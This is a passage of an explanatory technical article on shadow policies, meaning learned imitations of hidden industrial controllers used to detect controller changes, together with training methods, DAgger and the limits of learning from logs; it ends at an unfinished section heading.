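# Shadow policies: imitating a hidden controller to monitor it and check its safety

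## What a shadow policy is

A shadow policy is a learned model that runs beside an automatic controller and predicts the commands the controller will send. It receives the same inputs as the controller but sends no commands. Engineers use one when they cannot look inside the controller and have only a record of its inputs and outputs. If the imitation is good, a disagreement between the two can alert operators that the controller has changed. Operators might also put the imitation in charge when the controller fails, or study its safety in place of the controller's, but both uses are much more demanding.

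"Shadow policy" is not a standard term. In *Resilience via Blackbox Self-Piloting Plants*, Barbeau, Garcia-Alfaro and colleagues (2022) built a "controller proxy" for a simulated water plant. In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) describe their work as recovering a program from an industrial controller's logs. Both groups learn a controller's behaviour from the outside, but they connect the result to the plant quite differently.

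### The control loop

Engineers call the system under control the *plant*, whether it is a water tank, a drone or a power grid. The glossary entry *Control Loop*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists the other parts. Sensors measure the plant and send their readings to the controller. The controller interprets the readings using its set points, which are target values chosen by an operator, and sends a command to the actuators (valves, breakers, switches, motors). The actuators change the plant, the sensors measure it again, and the loop repeats.

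In the water plant of Barbeau and colleagues, a pump lifts water from a lower tank to an upper one, and the water runs back down through a second pipe. A remote controller switches the pump on when the upper tank falls below 30 per cent of its maximum level and off when it reaches 90 per cent. The sensor reading is the upper tank's water level, the command is "on" or "off", and the actuator is the pump.

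Under this rule, the tank's level alone does not determine what the controller will do. When the level is 60 per cent, the pump keeps running until it reaches 90 if the tank is filling, but stays off until it falls to 30 if the tank is draining. Barbeau and colleagues distinguish stateless controllers, which always make the same decision on the same input, from stateful ones, whose decisions also depend on the trend of the ongoing activity. The pump controller is stateful if its only input is the level, but stateless if the input also includes whether the pump is running.

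A *policy* is the rule that turns what the controller knows into a command. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, treat "policy" and "feedback controller" as two names for one thing and write it as

u_k = π_k(y_k, r_k)

where k counts time steps, y_k is the measured output of the plant, r_k is a reference such as a target level, and u_k is the command. For the pump, the previous command has to go in as well. A shadow policy is a second function, trained to produce a prediction û_k of the same command from the same information. The gap between u_k and û_k at one moment is the *residual*. With "on" as 1 and "off" as 0, the pump's residual is zero whenever the two agree.

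### Why a controller may be hidden

A hidden controller is one whose inputs and commands engineers can record but whose code, parameters or internal state they cannot read. Controllers often become hidden unintentionally. Chang and Khan describe how this happens to programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that run substations and water-treatment works. Their control logic is often decades old, and by then the source code has been lost, survives only in compiled form, or is held in a vendor's proprietary engineering tool. The plant's data archive still stores every input and output, typically once a second, so anyone moving the plant to a new controller has years of recorded behaviour but no program they can read.

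A controller can also be hidden because it runs remotely. In the two-tank plant, the controller runs in the cloud, and the local equipment has access only to the messages it exchanges with the controller.

An engineer may have every weight of a neural network and still be unable to state the rule it follows. Schoellig and colleagues say the opacity of modern learning methods makes verification harder. But the engineer can at least run the network on any input, whereas with an old PLC in live service they can mostly only watch.

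Some owners want their controllers to stay hidden. In *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020) address the concern that an outside observer can clone a deployed robot's policy without the owner's consent. To prevent this, they train a set of near-optimal policies together so that their demonstrations mislead anyone who tries to learn from them. An observer therefore can't always learn competent behaviour from a record of it. In most of the industrial cases, nobody is trying to mislead the observer in this way.

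### Three conditions

A model is a shadow policy of a hidden controller if it receives the controller's inputs, is scored on its agreement with the controller's commands, and has no output that reaches an actuator.

The input condition can be hard to meet. If the controller uses a signal that the model lacks, their outputs will differ even when there is no fault. Chang and Khan had this problem with HAI, a public dataset from a testbed that connects real industrial controllers to a simulated plant. The dataset does not include the controller's true inputs, so they had to reconstruct them. Their recovered program later raised 12 false alarms in 64 hours of data, all when the plant's load was within one megawatt of a switching threshold. They suspect that the controller was using a filtered or unexported signal there. Even when the condition is met, an error in a shared input affects both the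 controller and its shadow policy. If the level sensor in the upper tank sticks at 60 per cent while the pump is running, both will output "on" until the tank overflows, and the residual will stay at zero.

A shadow policy is an imitation because it is scored on how well it predicts the controller's commands, whichever learning algorithm is used to train it. Suppose the pump controller wastes electricity by running at the most expensive hours. A shadow policy should predict that waste, and a model that chose better hours would be a worse shadow policy. Barbeau and colleagues trained their proxy with deep Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that people normally use to find good actions by trial and reward. Their proxy is still an imitation, because they rewarded it for predicting the controller's command correctly, penalised it for getting the command wrong, and did not want it to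 explore alternatives.

The research car in *EDGAR* (2023) is the most literal example of keeping a shadow policy disconnected from the actuators. One of its four driving modes electronically separates every actuator interface but leaves the extra sensors and computers on, so the driving software can run in what the developers call ghost mode. A software setting could also disconnect the actuators, but less dependably. As long as the separation holds, the model's mistakes do no harm, but developers also can't observe their consequences, because the original controller produces every situation the model encounters.

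### Three ways to connect it

In the loosest connection, the model runs only on recorded data. Engineers log the controller's inputs and commands, feed the inputs to the model row by row, and compare its outputs with the logged commands. Chang and Khan call this replay and use it to judge all the programs they recover. The model's outputs have no effect on the plant. Replay suits migration to new hardware, where engineers need to check whether the new program does what the old one did, and they can repeat the comparison on identical data as often as they like.

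The same comparison can run live and raise an alarm. A sensible rule raises the alarm only if the mismatch lasts, because a single odd sample may mean only that the two programs switched a moment apart. On the HAI data, Chang and Khan required the residual to stay above 3,000 counts, the raw units of the recorded command, for ten seconds. In the pump plant, an "off" command that persists at 25 per cent would set off such an alarm. The operator then has to find out why. Somebody may have altered the threshold or tampered with the message on its way to the pump, or the model may be wrong about that part of the controller's behaviour.

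In the third arrangement, the shadow policy compares its decisions with the controller's and can take over. Barbeau and colleagues' proxy checks each command from the remote controller against its own decision and takes over the pump when the connection goes down. *PID-Piper* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2021) does something similar aboard drones and a rover under attack. A learned model replaces the main controller once the gap between them passes a threshold, and hands control back when the attack subsides.

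A model that takes over no longer meets the no-actuator condition. It is now a controller, and its record of agreement comes from a period when its outputs had no effect. For example, an imitation of the pump rule might wait until 28 per cent to output "on". Before the takeover, this is a brief error once per cycle, but the real controller has already started the pump. After the takeover, the tank drains to 28 per cent. In the two-tank design, the remote commands have also stopped arriving, so the model can't be scored against them when a score would matter most. It therefore seems best to call the model a shadow policy only until the takeover, and to judge it afterwards like any other controller.

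### Other models that run in the shadows

A shadow policy is most often confused with a model of the plant. In their survey, Schoellig and colleagues distinguish between methods that learn a policy and methods that learn the dynamics, meaning how the plant's state follows from its previous state and the command. For the water tanks, a plant model would predict the level five seconds from now, given that the pump is on, while a shadow policy would predict whether the pump will be on.

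The plant model and the shadow policy detect different faults. If the upper tank leaks, the plant model's predictions go wrong, but the controller still follows its rule, so the shadow policy's predictions still match what it does. If somebody changes the lower threshold from 30 to 20, the plant model stays accurate, but the shadow policy's predictions are wrong whenever the level falls through the twenties. Which model an operator wants depends on which kind of fault worries them, and there is a fair case for having both.

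Much anomaly detection uses the plant model. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) proposes keeping the predictive model that a learning agent built during training, using it in operation to forecast the next few states, and treating a large forecast error as a sign of trouble. *BALLAST* (2026), a design for defending industrial plants by continually varying their configuration, proposes 14 days of "shadow mode" at each new site. During that time the defence changes nothing while its digital twin learns the plant's dynamics from live sensor data. The defence may start acting only after the twin's error has stayed below 0.1 for seven consecutive days. Shadow mode meets the no-actuator condition, but the twin models the plant rather than the controller.

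In the car industry, "shadow mode" usually means testing a candidate system before release. Tesla used the term in a letter to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International reported in February 2018. New driving features ran in the background of customers' cars "without actuating vehicle controls", and Tesla compared their output with its existing Autopilot and with what drivers did. A shadow policy is connected in the same way, but disagreements are interpreted differently. A candidate that brakes earlier than the current system may be an improvement, whereas a shadow policy that does so has made a wrong prediction, unless the controller itself has changed.

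This kind of trial gives some reason to run a model live as well as on recordings or in isolated tests. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared two ways of vetting new software components for robots and other embodied agents. In each run of the experiment, shadow deployment revealed 17 cases of policy drift beyond those that sandbox tests had found. It also revealed 8 cases of unstable retrying, a fault that live timing exposed and the sandbox tests missed completely. The experiment did not involve imitations, but a shadow policy that performs well on a clean log could have similar timing problems.

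Gassert and Althoff (2024), in *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, use "shadow mode" for something less closely related. They train a reinforcement learner alongside an existing controller to outperform it. At each step both propose an action, and the system uses the learner's if its expected reward is higher. They test this in a simulated square where an agent must reach a goal. The existing controller heads straight for the goal and gets stuck behind any obstacle in the way. After training, the combined system still used the existing controller's action in more than 90 per cent of steps, and used the learner's mainly behind the obstacle.

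This learner fails two of the conditions because it is scored on reward and its actions reach the system even during training. One version also penalizes the learner for straying from the existing controller's action, which makes it imitate a little, but the penalty is there to help it earn reward. In the water plant, such a learner might learn that pumping at night is cheaper. That could be valuable, but the learner would be no use for telling whether the original controller had changed.

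The term also has an offline sense. *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a finished robot policy to recorded observations "in shadow mode", without executing any action on a robot or in a simulator. This step involves no imitation; its purpose is to choose the stiffness and damping of the lower-level controller that carries out the policy's actions.

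### Two hard cases

Imitation learning needs an expert to imitate. Schoellig and colleagues name two kinds, a human who gives demonstrations and a model predictive controller, which computes each command by optimising over a forecast of the plant's behaviour. Neither kind fits neatly into the definition of a shadow policy.

Suppose the engineers wrote the model predictive controller themselves. They can run its code on as many situations as they like, train a neural network on the outputs, and run the network beside the original with no link to the actuators. This meets all three conditions, but the controller isn't hidden. The engineers can run the code to see what it would do with the tank at 5 per cent, while the log of a pump that always starts at 30 contains no such reading. A close match to a controller whose code is available is therefore weak evidence of how well one could match a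 hidden controller, and it makes sense to reserve the term "shadow policy" for imitations of hidden controllers. The training techniques still carry over.

Engineers may also run a second copy of the control software instead of training a model to imitate it. *MARS* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) runs a "shadow" virtual PLC alongside the live one, with the same control program, applications and relevant inputs, to work out which application changed a variable on the live PLC. Some of the applications are closed-source, which shows that engineers can sometimes run a program without being able to read its code. Where a working copy exists, it will usually be a better reference than a model trained on logs.

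A human driver is harder to classify. A car can record the driver's steering and pedal movements, nobody can read the driver's internal state, and a model can predict the movements without controlling the car. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a form of shadow mode that builds its training signal partly from drivers' decisions. But the input condition is hard to meet, because drivers respond to things the cameras may not record, such as a siren, a pothole remembered from yesterday, or a passenger who feels sick. Some of the residual will then remain however much data the model gets.

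Whether a model that predicts a driver's steering from camera footage is a shadow policy seems to depend on the task. For keeping to a lane on a motorway, it nearly is, because the driver reacts mostly to things that a forward camera also records. For choosing an exit, it is not, because the choice depends on a destination that the footage does not contain.

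## Training a model to predict the controller's commands

Engineers usually train a shadow policy by *behavioural cloning*, which uses supervised learning to predict the controller's commands from recorded inputs. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, breaks the method into four steps: collect a dataset of the expert's behaviour (here, the hidden controller's), define a model, define a loss function, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss.

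### The objective

Suppose the log holds N pairs (x_i, u_i), where x_i is everything the model receives at moment i and u_i is the command the controller sent. Write π_θ for the model and θ for its adjustable parameters. Cloning looks for

θ* = argmin_θ (1/N) Σ_i ℓ(π_θ(x_i), u_i)

Training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss over the log, where the loss ℓ measures how wrong a single prediction is. The average covers only situations in the log, so errors in situations that the controller never encountered do not affect it.

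For discrete commands such as "on" and "off", the model outputs a probability for each command, and the usual loss is cross-entropy:

ℓ = −log p_θ(u_i | x_i)

If the controller sent "on", a model that gave "on" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. The loss is 0.7 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

For continuous commands, such as a valve position, the loss is usually the squared error (û − u)² or the absolute error |û − u|. An error of 10 units adds 100 to the squared loss but only 10 to the absolute loss. A few corrupted rows can therefore badly distort a squared-error fit, which is a reason to consider absolute error for old industrial logs.

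*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists cross-entropy and mean squared error as the typical losses for cloning. Minimising either one makes the recorded commands as probable as possible under the model, though for squared error this assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution with fixed variance.

### Two right answers to one input

Squared error works badly when the controller has two valid answers to the same input. Imagine a vehicle with an obstacle straight ahead, whose controller steers left (−1) half the time and right (+1) the other half. The average squared error of a prediction û is

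½(û + 1)² + ½(û − 1)² = û² + 1

If the controller steers left and right around an obstacle equally often, the average squared error is smallest at û = 0, which steers the vehicle into the obstacle. Absolute error helps little, because every prediction between −1 and +1 has the same average loss. If one command is more common, the average absolute error is smallest at that command. When both are equally common, a model trained with cross-entropy over the options "left" and "right" gives each a probability of one half. This is accurate, but anyone who needs a single prediction still has to pick one.

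A deterministic controller gives only one command for each model input if that input includes everything the controller uses. The same model input can correspond to different commands if it is missing one of the controller's inputs or the controller's memory, a problem covered in the next section. This can also happen with a model predictive controller (MPC), which finds its command by numerical search and may reach different solutions depending on where the search starts.

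In *Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC*, Marquez Julbe, Nubert and colleagues (2025) measured how much averaging hurts performance. Their MPC moved a seven-joint robot arm to a target pose, and they randomised the starting guess of its search. They trained one network on its commands by least squares, and also trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into samples from the whole spread of valid commands. In simulation, over 8,750 random pairs of start and goal, the MPC reached the target in 93 per cent of runs, the diffusion model in about 96 per cent and the least-squares network in 10 per cent. On the real arm, the corresponding figures were 88, 93 and 13 per cent.

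The diffusion model succeeded more often than the MPC it imitated, partly because the researchers had removed the MPC's unsatisfactory solutions, about 5 per cent of the dataset, before training. Removing them makes sense for building a better controller, but it is a mistake for a shadow policy, which should also predict the controller's failures. Otherwise the residual will rise every time the controller fails in its usual way.

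Because a diffusion model samples its commands, it may output "left" at one moment and "right" at the next, which makes the arm it controls jerk. Marquez Julbe and colleagues could run the model on hardware only after guiding each sample towards the previous command. A shadow policy cannot jerk the plant, but the same switching would cause false alarms. Comparing the controller's command with the nearest of several predicted commands would probably work better than comparing it with one random sample.

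### From a log to a working model

The first step is to pair each command with the readings the controller used to compute it, because the log may record them on different rows. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a robot's sensors measure at different rates and with different delays. A plant's data archive can add more delays. Suppose the archive in the two-tank water plant records levels immediately but commands two seconds late. The log will show the pump still off for two seconds after the level has dropped below 30 per cent, and a model trained on it will learn a threshold slightly too low.

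One remedy is to shift the commands by several candidate lags, fit a simple model at each, and keep the lag that gives the lowest error on held-out data. The comparison should focus on moments when the command changes, because almost any lag will fit at other times.

The engineers then choose the network's inputs. *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (Izquierdo Gómez, López Gajardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to imitate an MPC for a power converter that links two direct-current circuits. The network received the target voltage, three electrical measurements, the controller's previous command, and a correction term that the controller computes internally. The researchers could supply the correction term because they had the controller's algorithm. Engineers imitating a hidden controller would have to reconstruct the term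 from earlier measurements or do without it.

Past commands are useful inputs, but they can let a poor model score well. If the pump switches four times a day and the archive records one row per second, a model that repeats the previous command will be wrong on only 4 of 86,400 rows, even though it has learned nothing about the thresholds. Giving more weight to the rows around each switch increases the training penalty for this shortcut.

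Before fitting anything, the engineers should set aside some complete runs for testing, rather than a random selection of rows. At one row per second, the tank level hardly changes between neighbouring rows. After a random split, almost every test row has a near-copy in the training data, so a model that has merely memorised the log can score very well. De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026) note in *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* that MPC data are strongly correlated both within and between runs. They removed redundant points from their own dataset, reducing it from 1.19 million points to about 708,000. For the water plant, one fill-and-drain cycle could count as a run, but if the cycles all look alike, holding out entire weeks is safer.

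Fitting mostly involves trying several model sizes and checking each on the held-out runs. Izquierdo Gómez and colleagues tried between 2 and 40 units in their network's single hidden layer. They chose 10, the smallest number that could control the converter within its limits, because adding more improved accuracy only a little. They needed a small network because the converter requires a new command 50,000 times a second. A shadow policy for a water pump can be larger because it doesn't have to run that fast.

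The last step is to run the model beside the live controller, with the model still disconnected from the actuators. This can reveal timing faults or a signal whose units differ from those in the archive. The trial also needs to include unusual operating conditions. One of the converter networks followed the target voltage accurately with an electrical load connected, but had a relatively large steady error without one. Izquierdo Gómez and colleagues had expected this because they had tuned the network to recordings made with the load connected. A trial with the load connected throughout would not have revealed the problem.

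Papers on imitating MPCs usually validate the network by having it control the plant. That is a harder test than matching a live controller's commands, but passing it doesn't show that the commands match, because a network may control the plant well while sending noticeably different commands.

### What different models can represent

A *decision tree* sorts its inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests and gives a fixed output at the end of each branch. People can read such a tree, and it can represent the pump rule exactly with three tests. The first checks whether the pump is running. If it is, the second checks whether the level has reached 90 per cent; if it isn't, the third checks whether the level is below 30 per cent. But a standard tree tests one variable at a time and its output changes only in steps, so it can only approximate a smooth command. It might need hundreds of branches to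 imitate a valve that opens gradually.

A *feed-forward network* passes its inputs through layers of simple units. It can represent smooth relationships between many variables but has more trouble with abrupt switches. De Baecke and colleagues imitated an MPC that swings up a pendulum in minimum time. Such controllers tend to jump between extreme commands, and a smooth network needs many training examples near the jumps to reproduce them accurately. Izquierdo Gómez and colleagues report that most imitators in power electronics are feed-forward networks with just one hidden layer. The diffusion model for the robot arm had seven layers of 1,000 units each.

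A feed-forward network has no memory, but suitable inputs can sometimes make up for that. A common industrial controller, the proportional-integral (PI) controller, computes its command from the present error e_k (the gap between target and measurement) and the sum of all errors so far:

u_k = K_p e_k + K_i Σ_{j≤k} e_j

It might seem that an imitation needs the entire history. Subtracting the same equation for the previous step gives

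u_k = u_{k−1} + K_p(e_k − e_{k−1}) + K_i e_k

so the previous command and two errors are enough, at least until the command reaches an upper or lower limit. Even a linear model could then match the controller exactly.

A *recurrent network* has an internal state that it updates at every step, so it can represent behaviour that depends on a longer past. Suppose the pump controller never restarts the pump within ten minutes of stopping it. A feed-forward network that receives only the last five readings cannot represent this rule, but a recurrent network can in principle learn to time the ten minutes. Engineers who suspect a timer can instead add "time since last stop" as an input and keep the feed-forward network.

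A recurrent network's prediction depends on everything it has received since it started. After a restart, it needs a stretch of data before its internal state is reliable, and testing it on isolated rows reveals little about its accuracy in use. It therefore seems sensible to start with a tree or a small feed-forward network, and to use a recurrent one only if the simpler model's errors depend on events outside its input window.

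### Learning only from logs

Engineers' access to the controller limits how good the training data can be. For an old industrial controller, they usually have just *passive logs*, which cover only the situations that arose while the controller was running the plant.

Izquierdo Gómez and colleagues trained some networks only on 100,000 data points recorded during one experiment. None of these networks could keep the converter within its operating limits. The researchers suggest that training only on such data may fail to teach a model the controller's overall behaviour.

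The converter experiment is evidence against letting the model replace the controller, but much weaker evidence against using logs to watch for changes. While the original controller runs the plant, the situations a shadow policy meets may closely resemble those in the log. If the shadow policy controlled the plant instead, its own small errors would soon lead to situations that the log does not contain.

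### Choosing questions for an offline copy

Researchers who imitate MPCs nearly always have an offline copy of the controller, which they can query with any input they choose. They normally do this for speed. Schoellig and colleagues explain that a network is often much faster than the MPC it imitates, and takes the same time on every step. They report only a few hardware applications, including power electronics, robots and automotive control units.

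The speedup varies widely. De Baecke and colleagues' MPC could reliably produce only 1.4 commands a second, while their network could produce about 1,000 on a graphics processor. The diffusion model for the robot arm was 73 times as fast as its MPC. But the converter network took 5.3 microseconds per command, only about a quarter less than the original's 7.2.

When the inputs can be chosen freely, a regular grid covers the whole operating range evenly, but it quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Ten values for each of six inputs make a million combinations, and ten values for each of twelve make a trillion. Random sampling avoids the grid, but most of the sampled situations still seldom occur in operation. Simulated runs concentrate on realistic situations and may leave gaps elsewhere.

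Izquierdo Gómez and colleagues combined the two approaches. They sampled a million inputs at random, then gave each one a weight according to how closely it resembled recorded operation. If w_i is this weight, the training loss becomes the average of

w_i (u_i − π_θ(x_i))²

The weighting reduced prediction error on the recorded data by a third but raised it by about 10 per cent over the full range. When the network controlled the real converter, the weighting cut its voltage error from 0.85 to 0.62 volts, close to the MPC's 0.59. A small network has limited capacity, so it makes sense to use that capacity on the states the plant visits most often. The weighting could be a bad choice for a shadow policy that must also recognise the controller's response to emergencies.

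Marquez Julbe and colleagues collected their data from simulated runs, adding random noise to the MPC's commands when executing them. The noise pushed the arm off its normal path, so the dataset included the commands the MPC gave to bring it back. Doing this at a working water plant would require caution.

### Asking about the learner's own mistakes

A model in charge of the plant will reach some situations that the original controller avoids. The DAgger method (short for Dataset Aggregation), introduced by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, collects the controller's answers in those situations. Its loop runs as follows:

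1. Record the controller while it runs the plant, and train a first model by cloning.
2. Put the current model in charge and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the controller what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these states and answers to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new model on the whole collection and return to step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the model that performs best in validation.

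In step 2, the controller can take some of the decisions, which keeps a poor early model from wandering into irrelevant states. Ross and colleagues write the mixture in round i as

π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i

where π* is the controller, π̂_i is the current model and β_i is the share of decisions that the controller takes. In the simplest version, β is 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards.

One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and a linear model learned to steer from the game's images. With ordinary cloning, more demonstration laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. The car stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of DAgger.

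Results were similar in the platform game Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle, so a cloned player that ended up right against one had no example to follow and often got stuck. DAgger added these positions to the training data, and the player learned to get out of them.

DAgger also has better theoretical error bounds than cloning, and the section on takeover covers these bounds. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies DAgger to agents built on language models.

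Steps 2 and 3 are the obstacles for a hidden controller. *ASkDAgger* (2025) notes that running a novice policy while it is still learning can be unsafe. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that the method also requires continual access to the expert during training. An industrial controller in live service usually can't be queried about hypothetical states, and if it has memory, each query must include the history that led up to the state. A simulator and an offline copy of the controller would solve most of these problems. Without them, DAgger is rarely an option, though a shadow policy that will never take over needs it less.

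Even an offline copy of the controller may take a long time to compute each command. De Baecke and colleagues reduced the number of queries by training their network to predict the time remaining until the pendulum reached its target. During a good run, this prediction should fall steadily. Where it stalled or jumped, they queried the MPC at states around that point. The method matched DAgger's performance with less than half the data and in roughly a third of the training time.

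They then tested the network and the MPC in simulation from 1,000 random starting states. Both succeeded from 91.5 per cent of them, only the network from 4.2 per cent and only the MPC from 4.3 per cent. Their overall success rates were almost identical, but they failed from different starting states. That may be acceptable for a new controller, but a shadow policy is meant to imitate the existing one, and a similar success rate is not evidence that it behaves the same way.

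### Copying without the plant

An outsider may be able to send inputs to a controller without having access to the plant or a simulator, or even knowing the valid range of each input. Not knowing the ranges matters more for controllers than for image classifiers, because pixel values are known to run from 0 to 255, while one number in a controller's input might be an angle and the next a pressure.

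*Stealthy Imitation* (Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz, 2024) showed that copying is sometimes still possible. The researchers copied neural-network controllers for simulated robots without using the controllers' internal design, training method or reward. They used only the controllers' outputs to estimate which inputs the controllers normally received, then trained a copy on inputs of that kind. They scored each copy by the reward it earned on the task, as a share of the original controller's reward.

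On a simulated hopping robot, the copy reached 97 per cent after 5 million queries. On three tasks with a simulated robot arm, each with 10 million queries, the copies achieved about 100 per cent for reaching, 70 per cent for picking up and placing an object, and 21 per cent for sliding an object to a target. The researchers think the sliding task went badly because the arm acts mainly at the start and then waits, so the copy mostly learned to wait. A log from a pump that seldom switches has much the same problem.

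Zhuang and colleagues also explain why owners object to copying. Developing a good controller takes expertise, accurate simulation and real-world testing, so the owner may regard it as valuable intellectual property. The estimated inputs can reveal which sensors the system uses or how it processes their readings. A copy could also help someone prepare an attack that interrupts a service or damages equipment.

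One defence gives random answers to queries outside the range of inputs seen in training and answers valid queries normally. After 50 million queries, this cut the copy's score on the hopping robot from 98 per cent to 0. For two other simulated robots, the scores fell from 101 to 7 per cent and from 47 to 4 per cent.

These experiments used black-box queries on a neural network that receives the full state and needs no memory, so they do not show that the approach would work on an old industrial controller with timers and latches. The number of queries is also a barrier. At one per second, 5 million queries would take 58 days, and if the controller were still connected to its plant, each one could move a valve or a pump.

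## What recorded commands cannot reveal

A model can match every command in a log and still follow a different rule from the controller's. Statisticians call a system *identifiable* from some data if no two different versions of it would have produced the same data, and many hidden controllers are not identifiable from their logs. To conclude from a perfect match that the model has learned the controller's rule, an engineer has to assume that each command depends only on the current readings, that those readings varied independently, that the log contains everything the controller used, and that the model relies on the same readings as the controller. Some of these assumptions can be false in ways that do not affect the prediction error.

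### Controllers with memory

When the upper tank is between 30 and 90 per cent full, the pump controller's command depends on whether the tank is filling or draining. A model that receives only the tank's level must give the same answer in both cases. If the tank spends as much time filling as draining at 60 per cent, half the logged commands at that level are "on", and no amount of training can make the model right more than half the time there.

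Adding the lower tank's level doesn't help. The plant only moves water between the two tanks, so the upper level determines the lower one, and the same pair of levels occurs both as the upper tank fills and as it drains. Barbeau and colleagues avoided the problem by also giving their proxy the pump's current status. Two successive level readings would also work if the level changes between them by more than the sensor noise, because a rising level means the pump is running.

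Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, which extend the PI rule with a term for the latest change in the error, have the same problem, though their commands vary smoothly with the accumulated error. With K_p = 2, K_i = 0.1 and no derivative term, an error of 1 produces a command of 3 if the errors so far sum to 10, and 12 if they sum to 100. Subtracting successive commands removes the sum, as shown earlier for the PI controller, and the derivative term only adds one more past error to the inputs.

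This trick stops working when the command reaches a limit. Suppose a valve has been fully open for an hour. In some controllers the sum keeps growing throughout, so the valve stays open long after the error has changed sign. Others freeze the sum at the limit and start closing the valve much sooner. The two kinds of controller produce identical logs until the error changes sign while the valve is fully open. If that never happened during the recording, the log cannot show which kind the plant has.

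Mode switches are harder still. Suppose the pump controller has a storm mode that starts the pump at 50 per cent instead of 30. Both modes send the same commands while the level is above 50, so even a complete history since the operator changed the mode doesn't show which mode is active. The only real remedy is to record the mode flag.

For memory that does leave traces in the readings, engineers can train a model with an internal state of its own. Xie, Krupa and Bemporad (2026), in *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers*, imitated a controller for a simulated chemical reactor. The controller measures only the concentration of one chemical. A filter estimates the reactor's temperature from past measurements and commands, and an MPC then sets the temperature of the surrounding jacket every half hour. The imitation replaces both parts with two learned functions:

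z_{k+1} = f_z(z_k, y_k, r)

û_k = f_u(z_k, y_k, r)

Here y_k is the measured concentration, r is the target and z_k is the internal state, which has no preassigned meaning. Training starts the state at zero, runs the model through each recorded sequence, and adjusts both functions until the predicted commands match the recorded ones.

Starting z at zero is reasonable only because of how Xie and colleagues collected the data. Before each recording they ran the reactor for 30 steps, which gave the filter time to settle and brought the plant close to a steady state. In a log that begins in the middle of a disturbance, the filter may not have settled and the plant may not be near a steady state. An engineer can discard the model's first predictions while its state catches up. This should be enough for a filter in which the effect of past inputs gradually fades, but it may not be enough for a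 latch that an operator set two years earlier.

In the reactor study, the researchers weakened the MPC so that it looked only one step ahead, then trained two imitations of it, one purely to match its commands and one also to stabilise the reactor. Of 2,000 random starting states, the weakened MPC and the pure imitation succeeded from the same 1,208 and failed from the other 792. The stabilising version succeeded from 101 more. That makes it a better controller but a worse shadow policy than the pure imitation, which reproduced the original's failures.

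### Readings that always move together

Let x₁ and x₂ be the deviations of temperature and pressure from normal in a sealed vessel, in units where x₂ always equals 2x₁. Consider two control laws:

u = −x₁ − x₂

u = −3x₁

In the sealed vessel the first law becomes −x₁ − 2x₁ = −3x₁, so the two laws produce identical logs. If the vessel leaks, the temperature can be high while the pressure is normal. At the point (1, 0), for example, the first law gives −1 and the second gives −3.

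Any law u = ax₁ + bx₂ with a + 2b = −3 fits the log equally well. A linear model trained by gradient descent from zero weights ends up with the smallest weights that satisfy this equation, a = −0.6 and b = −1.2. It would predict −0.6 for the leaking vessel, which agrees with neither law. More data from the sealed vessel would not change this prediction.

The two-tank plant has the same flaw. Barbeau and colleagues' upper tank holds 500 centimetres of water, so the thresholds are at 150 and 450, and both tanks start at 400. If the tanks are equally wide, the levels always add up to 800. A model could learn to start the pump when the lower tank rises above 650, and it would match the log perfectly. If the plant then lost 100 centimetres of water, this model would not start the pump until the upper tank had fallen to 50, while the controller would still start it at 150. The operator would get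 an alarm about the controller when the fault was a leak.

Engineers call data *persistently exciting* if they vary enough to rule out such ambiguities. For a single signal, the test is to write every run of L successive values as a column of a matrix. The signal is persistently exciting of order L if no row of the matrix is a weighted sum of the others. A constant signal fails at L = 2, because the two rows are identical. For a linear rule without memory, a simpler condition is enough: the matrix Σ x_i x_iᵀ, summed over the log, must be invertible. In the sealed vessel it is a multiple of

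[1 2; 2 4]

whose determinant is zero.

#### Why good control makes poor data

A good controller holds the plant close to its target, so the readings vary little. Suppose a temperature controller has a gain of 2 and keeps the error within 0.1 degrees. Its command then moves by at most 0.2 either way. If the archive rounds commands to whole units, the log may show a constant, just as it would for a controller that did nothing.

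Small variation also makes sensor noise more harmful. If the archive's readings contain noise that the controller did not receive, perhaps because they come from a second sensor, a least-squares fit underestimates the gain. For one input, the expected estimate in a long log is

K · σ_x² / (σ_x² + σ_n²)

where K is the true gain, σ_x² is the variance of the reading the controller used, and σ_n² is the variance of the extra noise. When the two variances are equal, the estimate is half the true gain. Noise that reaches the controller as well is actually useful, because the controller responds to it and the log records the response.

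Most research on learning from closed loops tries to identify the plant rather than the controller, and feedback makes this difficult. *Informativity Conditions for Multiple Signals* (2025) points out that if every command is a fixed multiple of the state, u = Kx, there is no guarantee that the plant can be identified from the data, because the commands never vary independently of the state. In *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems*, Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues (2025) describe how measurement noise causes a second difficulty by passing through the controller into the plant's input. A model that ignores this can stay wrong even with unlimited data.

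Someone imitating the controller has an easier task, because u = Kx is the relation they want to learn. They still need x to vary in every direction that matters.

#### What an outside observer can infer

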